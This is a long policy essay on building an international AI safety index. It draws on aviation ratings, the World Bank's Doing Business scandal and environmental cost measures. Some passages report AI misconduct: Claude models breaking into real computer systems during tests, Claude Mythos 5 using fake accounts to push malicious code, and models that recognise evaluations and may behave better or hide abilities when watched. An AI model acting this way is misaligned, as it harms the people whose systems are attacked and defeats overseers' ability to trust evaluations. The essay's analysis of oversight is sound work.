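The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating foreign countries in the early 1990s, after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990. When a foreign airline wants to fly to the United States, the FAA checks whether the aviation authority in the airline's home country meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member countries. The assessors look at the country's aviation law and at whether the authority has enough trained staff and makes airlines fix the problems its inspectors find.

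The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if it meets the standards and Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American routes but can't add new ones. Mexico dropped to Category 2 in May 2021 and regained Category 1 in September 2023, after changing its aviation law and working with the FAA on the other failings. The FAA rates the country's aviation authority, so a careful airline can lose business because its government has too few inspectors.

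The aviation system separates two questions that Boren's bill combined: who sets the standard and who measures compliance. Kellman objected to an American standard. Roy praised the bill for using one but did not want an American agency to measure compliance.

| | American assessor | International assessor |
|---|---|---|
| **American standard** | Boren's index; the marine mammal findings | Roy's version of Boren's bill |
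| **International standard** | FAA ratings | Trager and colleagues' certification |

An FAA-style rating would suit the United States best for AI, because the United States would do the rating itself and the results would be harder to dismiss as American preference. But the FAA began rating countries only after aviation had a 1944 treaty and decades of detailed technical standards. AI has nothing comparable. The Seoul promises fill a few pages and bind only the companies that made them.

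### Whether independence cures bias

Roy's option, an American standard with an outside assessor, is therefore the easiest departure from Boren's design. Roy admitted that an international body would be more complicated to set up than an office in the EPA, but it might have more credibility, which he thought would make the results easier to enforce. He also hoped it would show when other countries had higher standards than the United States and so "raise our aspirations".

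The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports are a discouraging test of this idea. From 2003 the Bank compared how easy it was to start and run a company in different countries, eventually covering 190 economies. Governments cared enough about the ranking that some set up special teams to improve their place in it. Unlike the EPA, the Bank had no government above it, but its member governments paid for it.

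The Bank paused the reports in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, and ended them in September 2021. A law firm hired by the Bank reported that staff changed China's figures in the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leaders, who were then asking member countries, including China, for more capital. The changes raised China's score by about one point out of 100, which kept it from falling from 78th place to 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, disputed the findings about her role.

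An international AI assessor would be under similar pressure. It would probably need money from the United States and China, and would certainly need their developers' cooperation. If the two countries together supplied half its budget and nearly all the companies it scored, its director would have strong reasons to avoid embarrassing either. Readers can allow for an American agency's obvious bias, but they might not know about pressure on an international assessor. The pressure on *Doing Business* became public only after an investigation.

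Independence may still be useful, because an EPA administrator can also face pressure from a president who can dismiss them. But the case suggests that Roy's body would need safeguards in its design, such as funding fixed for several years and a rule that it publish the evidence behind each score. The World Bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, publishes its underlying data and gives no overall ranking. For AI, outsiders could repeat the tests on open-weight models and catch an altered figure without waiting for a whistleblower. They would be less likely to catch one that depended on confidential documents.

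### Studying the problem first

Bush thought that even an honest assessor would have lacked a method. He told the committee that there was little data outside the richer countries and no agreed way to compare the data that existed. For example, nobody had settled how much weight to give human health compared with natural resources. He suggested bringing together existing studies before making an index. In his written statement, he proposed involving several agencies and outside organisations, perhaps with the National Academy of Sciences in charge. He also suspected that the United States did not have the strictest standards in every area, even among developed countries.

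Researchers have already done some of this pooling for AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads with experts from about 30 countries, summarised the evidence on AI's risks and safeguards in January 2025 and again in February 2026. It does not score countries. Another review would probably produce better tests, but it could not settle Bush's question about weights. Scientists can estimate how much harm a weak biology safeguard might do, but somebody still has to decide how many points to deduct for it compared with reporting an incident late.

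Boren worried more about delay. He wrote that the bill's purpose was to act "now, before more damage is done". When Robert Morris of the US Council for International Business told him that many companies were adopting voluntary environmental principles, Boren asked why the country should leave the matter to chance. Michael Smith, a former trade official, thought that work through GATT might take two or three years.

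No general environmental code of the kind Baucus wanted ever became part of GATT or the WTO. The WTO's main environmental success is an agreement limiting subsidies for harmful fishing, which members began negotiating in 2001, concluded in 2022 and brought into force in September 2025.

AI developers release new models every few months. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. Bush gave 18 months as the length of a study the Office of Technology Assessment was conducting on trade and the environment. Even a study of that length would report on AI models that most users had abandoned. Boren's point about delay is therefore stronger for AI than it was for steel mills, whose furnaces last for decades.

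Starting early also carries a risk, as *Doing Business* showed. Once governments and investors care about a ranking, its publisher finds it hard to change the method or admit a mistake. An agency could reduce this risk by publishing the checklist results for a year or two before calculating any country figure. Developers would have time to correct errors, and Bush's experts could study real results while working on the method.

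Boren welcomed Bush's suggestion to hold international talks in parallel. An AI index could allow for such talks by noting whether each checklist item is based on American law alone or on something the developer or its government has also accepted. Z.ai could then dispute the American items but would still have to account for the framework it promised in Seoul.

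## Scoring practices that cannot be seen

Outsiders can easily confirm that Z.ai has not published the framework it promised in Seoul. It is much harder for them to find out how well Z.ai guards its model weights, and an index based only on what they can see would leave that out. The economist Clifford Russell, who sent a half-empty table to the 1991 hearing, had the same problem with European factories.

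Russell had spent two years on two projects comparing European and American environmental policy, according to the Senate Finance Committee's record. One was about charges on the wastewater that factories send into sewers. The other, which produced the table, was about how governments check that factories keep to their permits. For each country he tried to find out how often inspectors visited, whether they came unannounced, what they counted as a violation and what penalties were available.

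He found something to enter under penalties for every country, such as Germany's maximum fine of 100,000 marks for a polluter. But he wrote "not available" four times in the column on violations, and for three countries he could not establish whether visits were unannounced. A foreigner can look up penalties in the statute books. The missing information was about what officials actually did, which an index of practice needs to cover.

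Russell put some of this down to language. A German researcher with similar interests filled in much of the same framework for Germany, using only German-language sources. The rule for plants with continuous air monitoring turned out to be very precise. Over a year, every daily average had to stay below the limit, 97 per cent of half-hourly averages had to stay below 1.2 times the limit, and no half-hourly average could exceed twice the limit.

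He also suspected official secrecy but admitted that he couldn't prove it. He noted that the regional water authorities in England and Wales had kept their treatment plants' performance secret for about a decade after a law declared it open. He advised studying one country at a time, with native or very fluent speakers on each team.

Translation software has since removed much of the language problem, although a native speaker will still know better where a Chinese regulator posts its notices. Secrecy is the bigger obstacle for an AI index, and companies are responsible for most of it.

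### Who can check what

The evidence about a developer falls into four groups, according to who is able to check it.

| Evidence | Who can check it | What it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Anyone can read them | Safety frameworks, test reports, reporting policies |
| Model behaviour | Anyone who can use the model | Safeguards and dangerous abilities |
| Survey answers | Usually only the company | Whistleblowing, outside testing, some internal use |
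| Inside matters | Staff, and outsiders the company lets in | Internal use, security of the weights, resources spent on safety |

On the four-area checklist, an outsider can score "safeguards" by testing the model, and much of "testing" and "reporting and audit" from documents. Almost all of "security and internal use" belongs in the last row, as does the cost score.

Surveys provide little information about internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute sent companies 35 questions for its 2026 index, but only three were about internal deployment, compared with 16 about whistleblowing. Frameworks may not provide much either, since a company can meet California's requirement to address the risks of internal use without promising anything. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) includes a criticism by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's legal compliance framework has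 no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know the facts either. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481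 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

If an index-maker had sent Anthropic a questionnaire at the end of July, an honest answer would have been wrong. Correcting the mistake took a request from outsiders and some luck.

### Which companies don't answer

The four companies that did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, had the four lowest scores. These four averaged 0.58, while the companies that answered averaged 1.83.

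There are 126 ways to pick four companies out of nine, so if answering had nothing to do with the grades, the four companies that did not answer would be the bottom four only once in 126 times. The pattern is a little more fragile than this suggests, because Alibaba Cloud finished 0.01 below Z.ai, which did answer. But even if those two had swapped places, the companies that did not answer would still have been near the bottom.

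Careless companies may be less willing to answer. A company without a whistleblowing policy has little reason to fill in 16 questions about one. Not answering may also have lowered the grades, since a company with a good unpublished policy gets no credit for it if it never returns the form.

Answering the survey was also one of the index's indicators, though this can't explain much of the 1.25 gap between the two groups. It was one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so if the experts had weighted everything equally, it would have made up a sixtieth of the overall grade. Getting an A+ instead of an F on it would then raise a company's score by 4.3 ÷ 60, or about 0.07. That is seven times the gap between Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, so Alibaba Cloud may have come sixth because it didn't answer.

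The indirect effect could be much larger, because the experts used the answers as evidence for other indicators. xAI, for example, had answered in earlier editions, and when it stopped, its overall grade fell from D to F. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but they would also have found none if xAI had a team it had never described to anyone.

DeepSeek and Mistral also did badly on the benchmarks, so their low grades probably aren't just the result of silence. But Alibaba Cloud got the same grade for current harms as Z.ai. An index-maker who assumed that every silent company was careless would probably be right about some and unfair to Alibaba Cloud.

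### What American developers withhold

The home standard depends partly on what American developers do, and much of that is also hidden. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long report on the risks from its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's section on misalignment for METR. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

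The reviewers read the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

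Practices that outsiders cannot see are a serious problem for an index. Anthropic had the best grade in the industry, but an assessor who scored its internal monitoring from the public report would have given it too high a mark, and nobody outside the company can say by how much.

The report's section on automated research raised a similar problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the company's July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

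METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. If that is true, publishing them could make the world less safe, so an index shouldn't treat every refusal to publish as a fault.

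A US agency might get some of this information through California, where large developers file summaries of the risks from internal use. It would have no such summary from DeepSeek. A comparison between the United States and China would then partly reflect what each country's companies must tell American officials.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, so its behaviour may be less reliable evidence than it seems, even though testers can observe it directly. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as made-up company names or a suspiciously convenient opportunity for wrongdoing.

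*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models were given 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each source, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher rating about 83 per cent of the time. The figure for the human comparison group was 92 per cent. The models tested are now well over a year old, and newer ones are much more capable.

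Even people with very good access find it hard to tell whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

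If the developer and a government laboratory can't settle the question, an index-maker working from published results has little chance. It would be sensible to treat a good result on a behaviour test as an upper estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary use. A bad result is more reliable, since a model has little reason to behave worse when it thinks someone is watching. (Tests of ability are different, because a model might hide what it can do.)

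### Zeros and averages

The invented country from earlier had two developers and an attainment of 0.44. Suppose that neither developer lets anyone check its security and internal use. Their true scores in that area are still 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.34 for the country, but the index-maker doesn't know this. Suppose also that developers elsewhere who allowed checks averaged 0.5 in that area. The country's attainment then depends on what score the index-maker uses in place of the missing ones.

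| Rule | Security and internal use | Attainment |
|---|---|---|
| Score the gap as zero | 0 | 0.355 |
| Fill in the average of checked developers | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Report bounds | 0 to 1 | 0.355 to 0.605 |
| Assign a punitive default value | 0.2 | 0.405 |
| Draw an adverse inference against Developer A only | 0 for A, 0.5 for B | 0.393 |
| Audit both developers | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Scoring gaps as zero gives every developer with any security a reason to show it. It's also simple, and nobody can accuse the index-maker of guessing. But a zero means the developer does nothing, and the index-maker has no evidence of that.

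The rule also pressures companies to publish information that should stay private, since a detailed account of how a company protects its weights could help a thief. If the index-maker accepts unverified answers, a company can avoid a zero just by describing its practices favourably.

Giving an unseen practice an average score avoids accusing anyone, and statisticians often do something similar when data are missing by accident. The Shanghai centre's index of governments estimated missing figures from similar countries, which is fairly harmless for renewable energy. This approach works badly when companies can choose what to hide.

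Suppose an index gives developers that withhold their security data the average score of those that disclose it. Five developers have true scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If all of them disclose, the average is 0.5, so the two lowest can raise their scores by withdrawing their data. The remaining three average 0.7, so the developer at 0.5 withdraws too. The average rises to 0.8, and the developer at 0.7 withdraws. Only the best developer still discloses, and all five now score 0.9.

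Real companies wouldn't follow the sequence so exactly. But both developers in the invented country score below 0.5, so both would gain from secrecy, and the more careless one would gain more.

### Reporting a range

Instead of guessing, the index-maker can calculate the country's score twice, once with the missing figure at its lowest possible value and once with it at its highest. The results are the bounds. With security and internal use unknown, attainment lies between

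$$\frac{0.68 + 0.54 + 0 + 0.2}{4} = 0.355 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.68 + 0.54 + 1 + 0.2}{4} = 0.605$$

If the developers also keep their safety spending secret, the cost score could be anything from 0 to 1. With the same weights and technology score as before, the country index lies between

$$0.5 \times 0.355 + 0.25 \times 0.6 + 0 = 0.328$$

and

$$0.5 \times 0.605 + 0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.703$$

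The original single figure was 0.495. A reader given a range of 0.328 to 0.703 instead would know much less about the country but would learn nothing false. Two thirds of the range comes from the missing cost score and one third from security and internal use.

Ranges can make it impossible to rank countries. If a second country opens all its records and scores 0.6, it could be better or worse than the first, whose range is 0.328 to 0.703. The two could be ranked with certainty only if the second country scored outside that range.

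Ranking is even harder if both countries have the same gaps, because each range is then 0.375 wide. If the second country had perfect scores for everything outsiders could see, its index would lie between 0.625 and 1. If it scored zero for everything visible, its index would lie between 0 and 0.375. Either range would overlap with the first country's, so no country with the same two gaps could be ranked against it with certainty.

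The comparison in Section 5, "as compared to the United States", increases the uncertainty further. In the earlier example, American developers averaged 0.8 on their own checklist. If their security was also unknown and they averaged 0.8 in the other three areas, their attainment would lie between 0.6 and 0.85. The foreign country's attainment could then be anywhere from 42 per cent of the American level to slightly above it.

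A critic could fairly call this too cautious. It is very unlikely that the perfect-looking country neglects security completely and spends nothing on safety while the mediocre-looking one scores perfectly on both, as would have to be true for the perfect-looking country to be worse. The index-maker could narrow the ranges by assuming, for instance, that no developer's security score is below 0.1 or above 0.8. But the economist Charles Manski, who developed much of the theory of bounds, warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. The index-maker should therefore also publish the widest range, so that readers who reject the assumption can see what can be concluded without it.

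Bounds also help to decide which developer to check first. If only Developer A allowed a check and scored 0.4, the country's attainment would lie between 0.425 and 0.5. The range would shrink from 0.25 to 0.075, because A accounts for 70 per cent of exports. Checking only Developer B would leave a range of 0.175.

A range gives developers less incentive to disclose their practices than a score of zero does. Journalists like single numbers, and many would report the middle of the range, which for attainment is 0.48, higher than the country deserves. To encourage disclosure, an index-maker could rank countries by their lower bounds, but that produces the same ranking as scoring every gap as zero.

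### Making silence expensive

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the carbon dioxide that factories emitted in making steel, cement and some other goods. The charges began in January 2026, after a trial period. If a producer doesn't supply emissions data, the mechanism charges the importer at a default rate, which may be higher than the producer's true emissions would justify (Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag, *A voluntary export fee (VEF) on pollution*, 2026).

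For most goods, the default is the exporting country's average emissions plus a mark-up of 10 per cent in 2026, rising to 30 per cent from 2028. Suppose a mill emits one ton of carbon dioxide for each ton of steel, in a country where the average is two. If it supplies no data in 2026, the EU treats each ton of its steel as having caused 2.2 tons of emissions. That gives the mill a good reason to measure its emissions, whereas a mill that emits three tons has a good reason to accept the default.

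A default value of 0.2 for AI security has the same effect. Developer A, with a true score of 0.4, gains by allowing a check, while Developer B, at 0.2, gains nothing. The index-maker can therefore infer that a developer that stays silent probably expects to score 0.2 or less, but this inference is weak if the developer has another reason for silence, such as protecting a trade secret.

An AI default would also rest on less evidence than a carbon default. Engineers know roughly how much carbon dioxide a blast furnace emits, but very few outsiders have ever scored a frontier developer's security. The first AI defaults would be close to guesswork, so the index-maker should label them as penalties for withholding data to keep readers from mistaking them for estimates.

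American trade law tries to distinguish companies that can't provide information from those that refuse to. When information is missing in a duty investigation, the Commerce Department first fills the gap with whatever facts it has. If it finds that a company or government did not cooperate to the best of its ability, it can draw an adverse inference, which means choosing facts that count against that party. This is meant to prevent a party from getting a better result by refusing to answer than by answering.

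Congress wrote the current version of this rule in 1994, but Commerce could already use the "best information available" against uncooperative companies when Boren introduced his bill. The duties in Section 3 would therefore have come with a way to handle a failure to answer, but the index in Section 5 had none.

Adverse inferences can penalize the wrong party. In a series of cases about Chinese goods, China's government did not fully explain how a state bank lent money to foreign buyers. The US Department of Commerce assumed that the exporters' customers had used these loans and raised the exporters' duties, often by 10.54 percentage points, even when the exporters and their customers both declared that the customers had not used them. The US Court of International Trade repeatedly sent these decisions back to Commerce.

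AI developers could easily end up in the same position. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An American agency compiling an index may not count as such a body, but a cautious lawyer at DeepSeek might still advise against sharing data with it. It would be unfair to score DeepSeek's security as zero because the Chinese authorities had refused permission.

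But if DeepSeek gets an average score because the law bans it from answering, a government can protect its worst companies by imposing a similar ban. It is better to leave the developer's score blank, report the country's score as a range, and say which government caused the gap. Scorers should draw adverse inferences only from the silence of developers that were free to answer.

### Letting auditors in

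All these rules are substitutes for finding out what a developer actually does. An audit replaces the missing figure with a checked one, if the developer gives the auditor access.

China has given way on a similar point before. For more than a decade it did not let American inspectors check the work of Chinese accounting firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to stop trading in those companies' shares after three years without inspections. Alibaba was one of the companies at risk. Beijing agreed to inspections in August 2022, and that December the American audit regulator said it had complete access for the first time. The threat worked because the companies wanted American investors. It would not apply to DeepSeek, which has no American listing.

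Four American developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, voluntarily took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their own companies, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave METR access to internal models and private information. No Chinese developer took part, but the study shows that outsiders can examine internal use.

Access varies a great deal, even between the same two organisations. METR has worked with Anthropic on at least three sets of terms since the summer:

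| Work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section | The internal version of the risk report | Veto or redact it (it did neither) |
| Assessment of research speed | Internal data, the private report and staff interviews | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that it had |
| Embedded team, from October | Company tools and systems, almost on a par with Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto over METR's risk analysis |

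Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free. The embedded team has six members, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Work on this scale at a dozen developers every year would need a sizeable staff, and METR's assessment covered only one question.

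A reader who sees "audited" beside a score can't tell which of these arrangements produced it. Accountants deal with this by stating how much assurance they offer. For limited assurance, they make fewer checks and report that nothing came to their attention to suggest the figures were wrong. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to give a positive opinion that the figures are right.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a similar scale for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest of its four levels is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

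An index could print the audit level next to each score and use it to set the width of the range. Suppose a light audit found that Developer A's security was between 0.2 and 0.6, and Developer B still refused any check. The country's attainment would lie between 0.39 and 0.535, compared with 0.355 to 0.605 with no audit. A developer that wanted a narrower range would have to allow a deeper audit. This is a fairer incentive than scoring unseen practices as zero, because it rewards openness without assuming the worst about a company that has only just started.

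Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR acknowledges the social ties and says it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, connections that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

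Gyges wrote a month before the embedded team started, and the October terms address part of the complaint about control, but they don't make the access permanent. The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will be better in this respect, since a company can't cancel a legal requirement because it dislikes the findings. Still, METR's published criticism of Anthropic's monitoring suggests that an auditor can be useful without being fully independent. METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May, and expected the company to revise the public version in line with an updated review.

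Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and good results on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to do well on them.

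Her objection is convincing for misalignment, and an index should not score it precisely based on an audit. The objection matters less for the ordinary facts on the checklist. An auditor can find out who can copy the weights, when staff began using a model widely, and when the company finished testing it, without judging whether the model is misaligned. With access to OpenAI's records, an auditor could check both dates behind the company's admission that outside testing ended after broad internal use had begun.

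## Whether technology and spending show safety

An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could also see what the company spends on safety and which safety tools it runs. Boren's bill singled out both, and the AI formula gives them half its weight. Economists have since tried to measure strictness by what companies spend on pollution control, and most of the problems they met would also affect an AI index.

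### What companies said pollution control cost

At the 1991 hearing, Max Baucus asked James Hermesdorf, president of the sausage-casing maker Teepak, how much the company's foreign rivals gained from weaker pollution rules. Hermesdorf kept citing other costs, and Baucus had to rephrase the question several times. According to the Senate Finance Committee's record, Hermesdorf eventually said that a rival could have a cost advantage of up to 50 per cent, and that "20 percent of that advantage" came from not meeting American pollution standards. Taken literally, that is up to 10 per cent of costs, but a moment later he said 10 to 20 per cent.

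His own figures make even 10 per cent look high. In 1990 the Danville plant spent $1.6 million on running its pollution controls and $1.4 million on new ones. Teepak's sales were about $300 million a year. If Danville, one of its two major American plants, accounted for only a third of those sales, the $3 million came to 3 per cent of the plant's sales. Hermesdorf may have had other costs in mind, such as research. But he also stood to gain from a high estimate, because the bill would have put a duty on his competitors' products.

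The Census Bureau's regular survey of what American manufacturers spent on pollution control was a better source. Manufacturers reported costs of 0.8 per cent of sales for 1991. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Industry, Technology, and the Environment* (1994), the true figure may have been 20 to 30 per cent higher, partly because the bureau didn't ask about interest, fines, training, research or lost productivity. Viskase, another casing maker, complained to the Senate committee that the survey left out its large research costs.

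Census figures put the cost of pollution control for copper at 4 cents a pound in 1985, but four other sources that had examined smelting firms put it at 7.5 to 15 cents. Producing a pound of copper cost about 65 cents in total.

Some companies made the opposite mistake and included spending on worker safety. Plant managers also sometimes labelled an investment as environmental because that made it easier to get approved.

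A survey of AI developers would probably have both problems. When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, much of what it gave up may have been time, which an accountant would not record as safety spending. A manager who wants more chips may get them more easily by calling a project safety research.

### Spending that also improves the product

Car makers reduced solvent fumes by getting more of their paint onto the car and less into the air, but the Office of Technology Assessment notes that they did this partly to save paint. Teepak combined its safety and quality programmes in 1987 because Hermesdorf thought they needed the same attitudes. In cases like these, nobody can say exactly how much of the money went on protection.

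This problem is worse for AI. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and less likely to do something nobody wanted. Defending an agent against hijackers prevents harm and helps to sell the agent to banks.

Suppose a developer with a budget of $1 billion spends $20 million on tests for dangerous abilities and $100 million on training its model to behave as intended. Its safety spending is 2 per cent of its budget if an accountant counts only the tests, and 12 per cent if the accountant also counts the training. If American developers spend 4 per cent, the first method gives a cost score of 0.5 and the second gives the maximum of 1.

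Countries also differed in what they counted as spending on pollution control. German surveys included equipment that a factory needed for technical reasons anyway, while American ones excluded it. Germany and Japan counted noise control, and Canada and the Netherlands counted interest. A Chinese AI developer might reasonably count the cost of screening out banned political content as safety spending, because Chinese law requires it, but that screening wouldn't protect an American hospital from a cyberattack.

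Even with one definition of spending, which country ranks higher can depend on what the index-maker divides by. In 1990 American manufacturers put 6.25 per cent of their capital spending into pollution control, and West German manufacturers put in 4.2 per cent. But the German manufacturers invested more relative to their sales, so their pollution control investment was 0.26 per cent of sales, against 0.22 per cent in the United States.

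### Careful or merely inefficient

High spending can mean that a company is very careful or that it uses an expensive method. The Office of Technology Assessment found that some new processes in the pulp and paper industry cost slightly more to install than conventional waste treatment but were cheaper overall, because they produced less waste to treat. A mill that switched would have spent less on pollution control without becoming less careful.

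Anthropic has had a similar experience with a program that screens an AI model's requests and answers. In tests Anthropic published in early 2025, the program cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but the model needed 23.7 per cent more computing power to run. Anthropic says a version it described in January 2026 added only about 1 per cent. A cost score would record this as a large cut in safety spending, and a rival that kept using the older, more expensive method would look more careful.

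Differences in wages also distort the comparison. If a San Francisco developer pays 50 safety engineers $500,000 each and a Hangzhou developer pays 50 equally good engineers $150,000 each, the first spends $25 million a year and the second $7.5 million. An index-maker could adjust for pay, but the same adjustment would be wrong for computing power, which may cost a Chinese developer more because American export controls restrict access to the best chips.

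### Levinson's adjustment

Some industries have to spend more on pollution control than others under the same rules. A state full of paper mills will have higher costs than one full of printers, even if its regulators are lenient. Levinson's *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs* (2001) corrected for this by comparing what manufacturers in each American state spent with what would be expected from the state's mix of industries.

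Let $P_s$ be what manufacturers in state $s$ spend on running their pollution controls, and $Y_s$ their output. For each industry $i$, $Y_{is}$ is its output in the state, and $P_i$ and $Y_i$ are its spending and output nationwide. Actual spending per dollar of output, predicted spending and the index are then

$$S_s = \frac{P_s}{Y_s}, \qquad \hat{S}_s = \frac{1}{Y_s}\sum_i Y_{is}\,\frac{P_i}{Y_i}, \qquad S^*_s = \frac{S_s}{\hat{S}_s}$$

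Suppose paper mills nationwide spend 4 cents per dollar of output and printers spend 0.2 cents. A state whose output is half paper and half printing would be expected to spend 2.1 cents. If it spends 2.5 cents, its index is 2.5 ÷ 2.1, or about 1.19, which suggests that its rules are stricter than average.

The correction changed the states' ranking a good deal. Between 1977 and 1994, New Jersey's manufacturers spent an average of 1.58 cents per dollar of output and Oregon's spent 1.39 cents. But New Jersey had more of the dirty industries, so its average index was 0.82, while Oregon's was 1.22. New Jersey fell from 20th place to 34th, and Oregon rose from 24th to 12th.

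An AI index would need a similar correction for size, because some safety work costs about the same for any developer. For example, a hypothetical developer with $500 million to spend would need as many biologists as one with $10 billion to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the smaller developer would spend a larger share of its budget on safety.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
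|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Safety spending | $400 million | $30 million |
| Share of budget | 4% | 6% |
| Average share for developers of that size | 3% | 8% |
| Actual share ÷ average share | 1.33 | 0.75 |

By share of budget, the small developer looks more careful. After the adjustment, the large one does.

The adjusted figure still compares a company only with others like it. If every small developer neglected security equally, each would get a ratio of 1. The spending needed also depends on the model's capability. If the small developer's model is as dangerous as the large one's, it needs roughly the same tests and protection against theft, and $30 million may not pay for them.

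There are also few frontier developers, so each average would cover only a handful of companies. Levinson had data on 19 industries in 48 states, and some of his results still made little sense. For example, Rhode Island went from 42nd most costly in 1986 to 4th in 1988. He found this hard to believe and thought it was probably due to sampling error or the state's small size.

### Why better data would not be enough

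Levinson had also built an index that used confidential records of individual factories and controlled for their size, age and specific industry. For 1988, its correlation with the industry-adjusted index was only 0.19 (1 would be perfect agreement), although both were serious attempts to measure the same thing in the same country.

He then compared his index with five other measures of states' environmental efforts, including rankings by campaign groups. The five agreed fairly well with one another, but all correlated negatively with the cost index. One reason is that factories in the dirtiest places often have to clean up the most. Los Angeles, for example, had the worst air in the United States and the toughest emission standards.

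The same could happen with AI. A developer whose model can write working cyberattacks on power stations should spend more on safeguards than one whose model can't, so high spending might indicate a dangerous model as much as a careful developer.

Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, call this kind of problem simultaneity and list it as one of four obstacles. Another is industrial composition, the difference between paper mills and printers. The other two also have AI versions:

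- **Multidimensionality.** A country can be strict about air and lax about water. A developer can spend heavily on stopping jailbreaks and almost nothing on protecting its weights.
- **Capital vintage.** Rules are often stricter for new factories than for old ones, so a region with new factories has higher costs. An AI developer preparing its first frontier model has to build tests that an established rival already owns.

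A country's spending on pollution control can depend heavily on the year measured. Japanese manufacturers put 16 per cent of their investment into it in 1975, when new air pollution rules were being introduced, but only about 2 per cent in later years. Much of the equipment from the 1970s presumably kept working, so a low figure for 1985 didn't mean that manufacturers had stopped caring about pollution.

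Brunel and Levinson argue that these four obstacles to measuring strictness are conceptual, though people often treat the task as one of collecting data. If the obstacles are conceptual, auditing every AI developer's accounts would solve the reporting problems but leave all four in place.

Strictness can be measured without using costs. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* describes an index that combines scores for countries' policies from the 1990s to 2012. The index correlates fairly well with surveys of how strict people think the rules are and with measures based on environmental results. This agreement is encouraging, although Levinson's five rankings also agreed with one another.

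### What AI developers' accounts show

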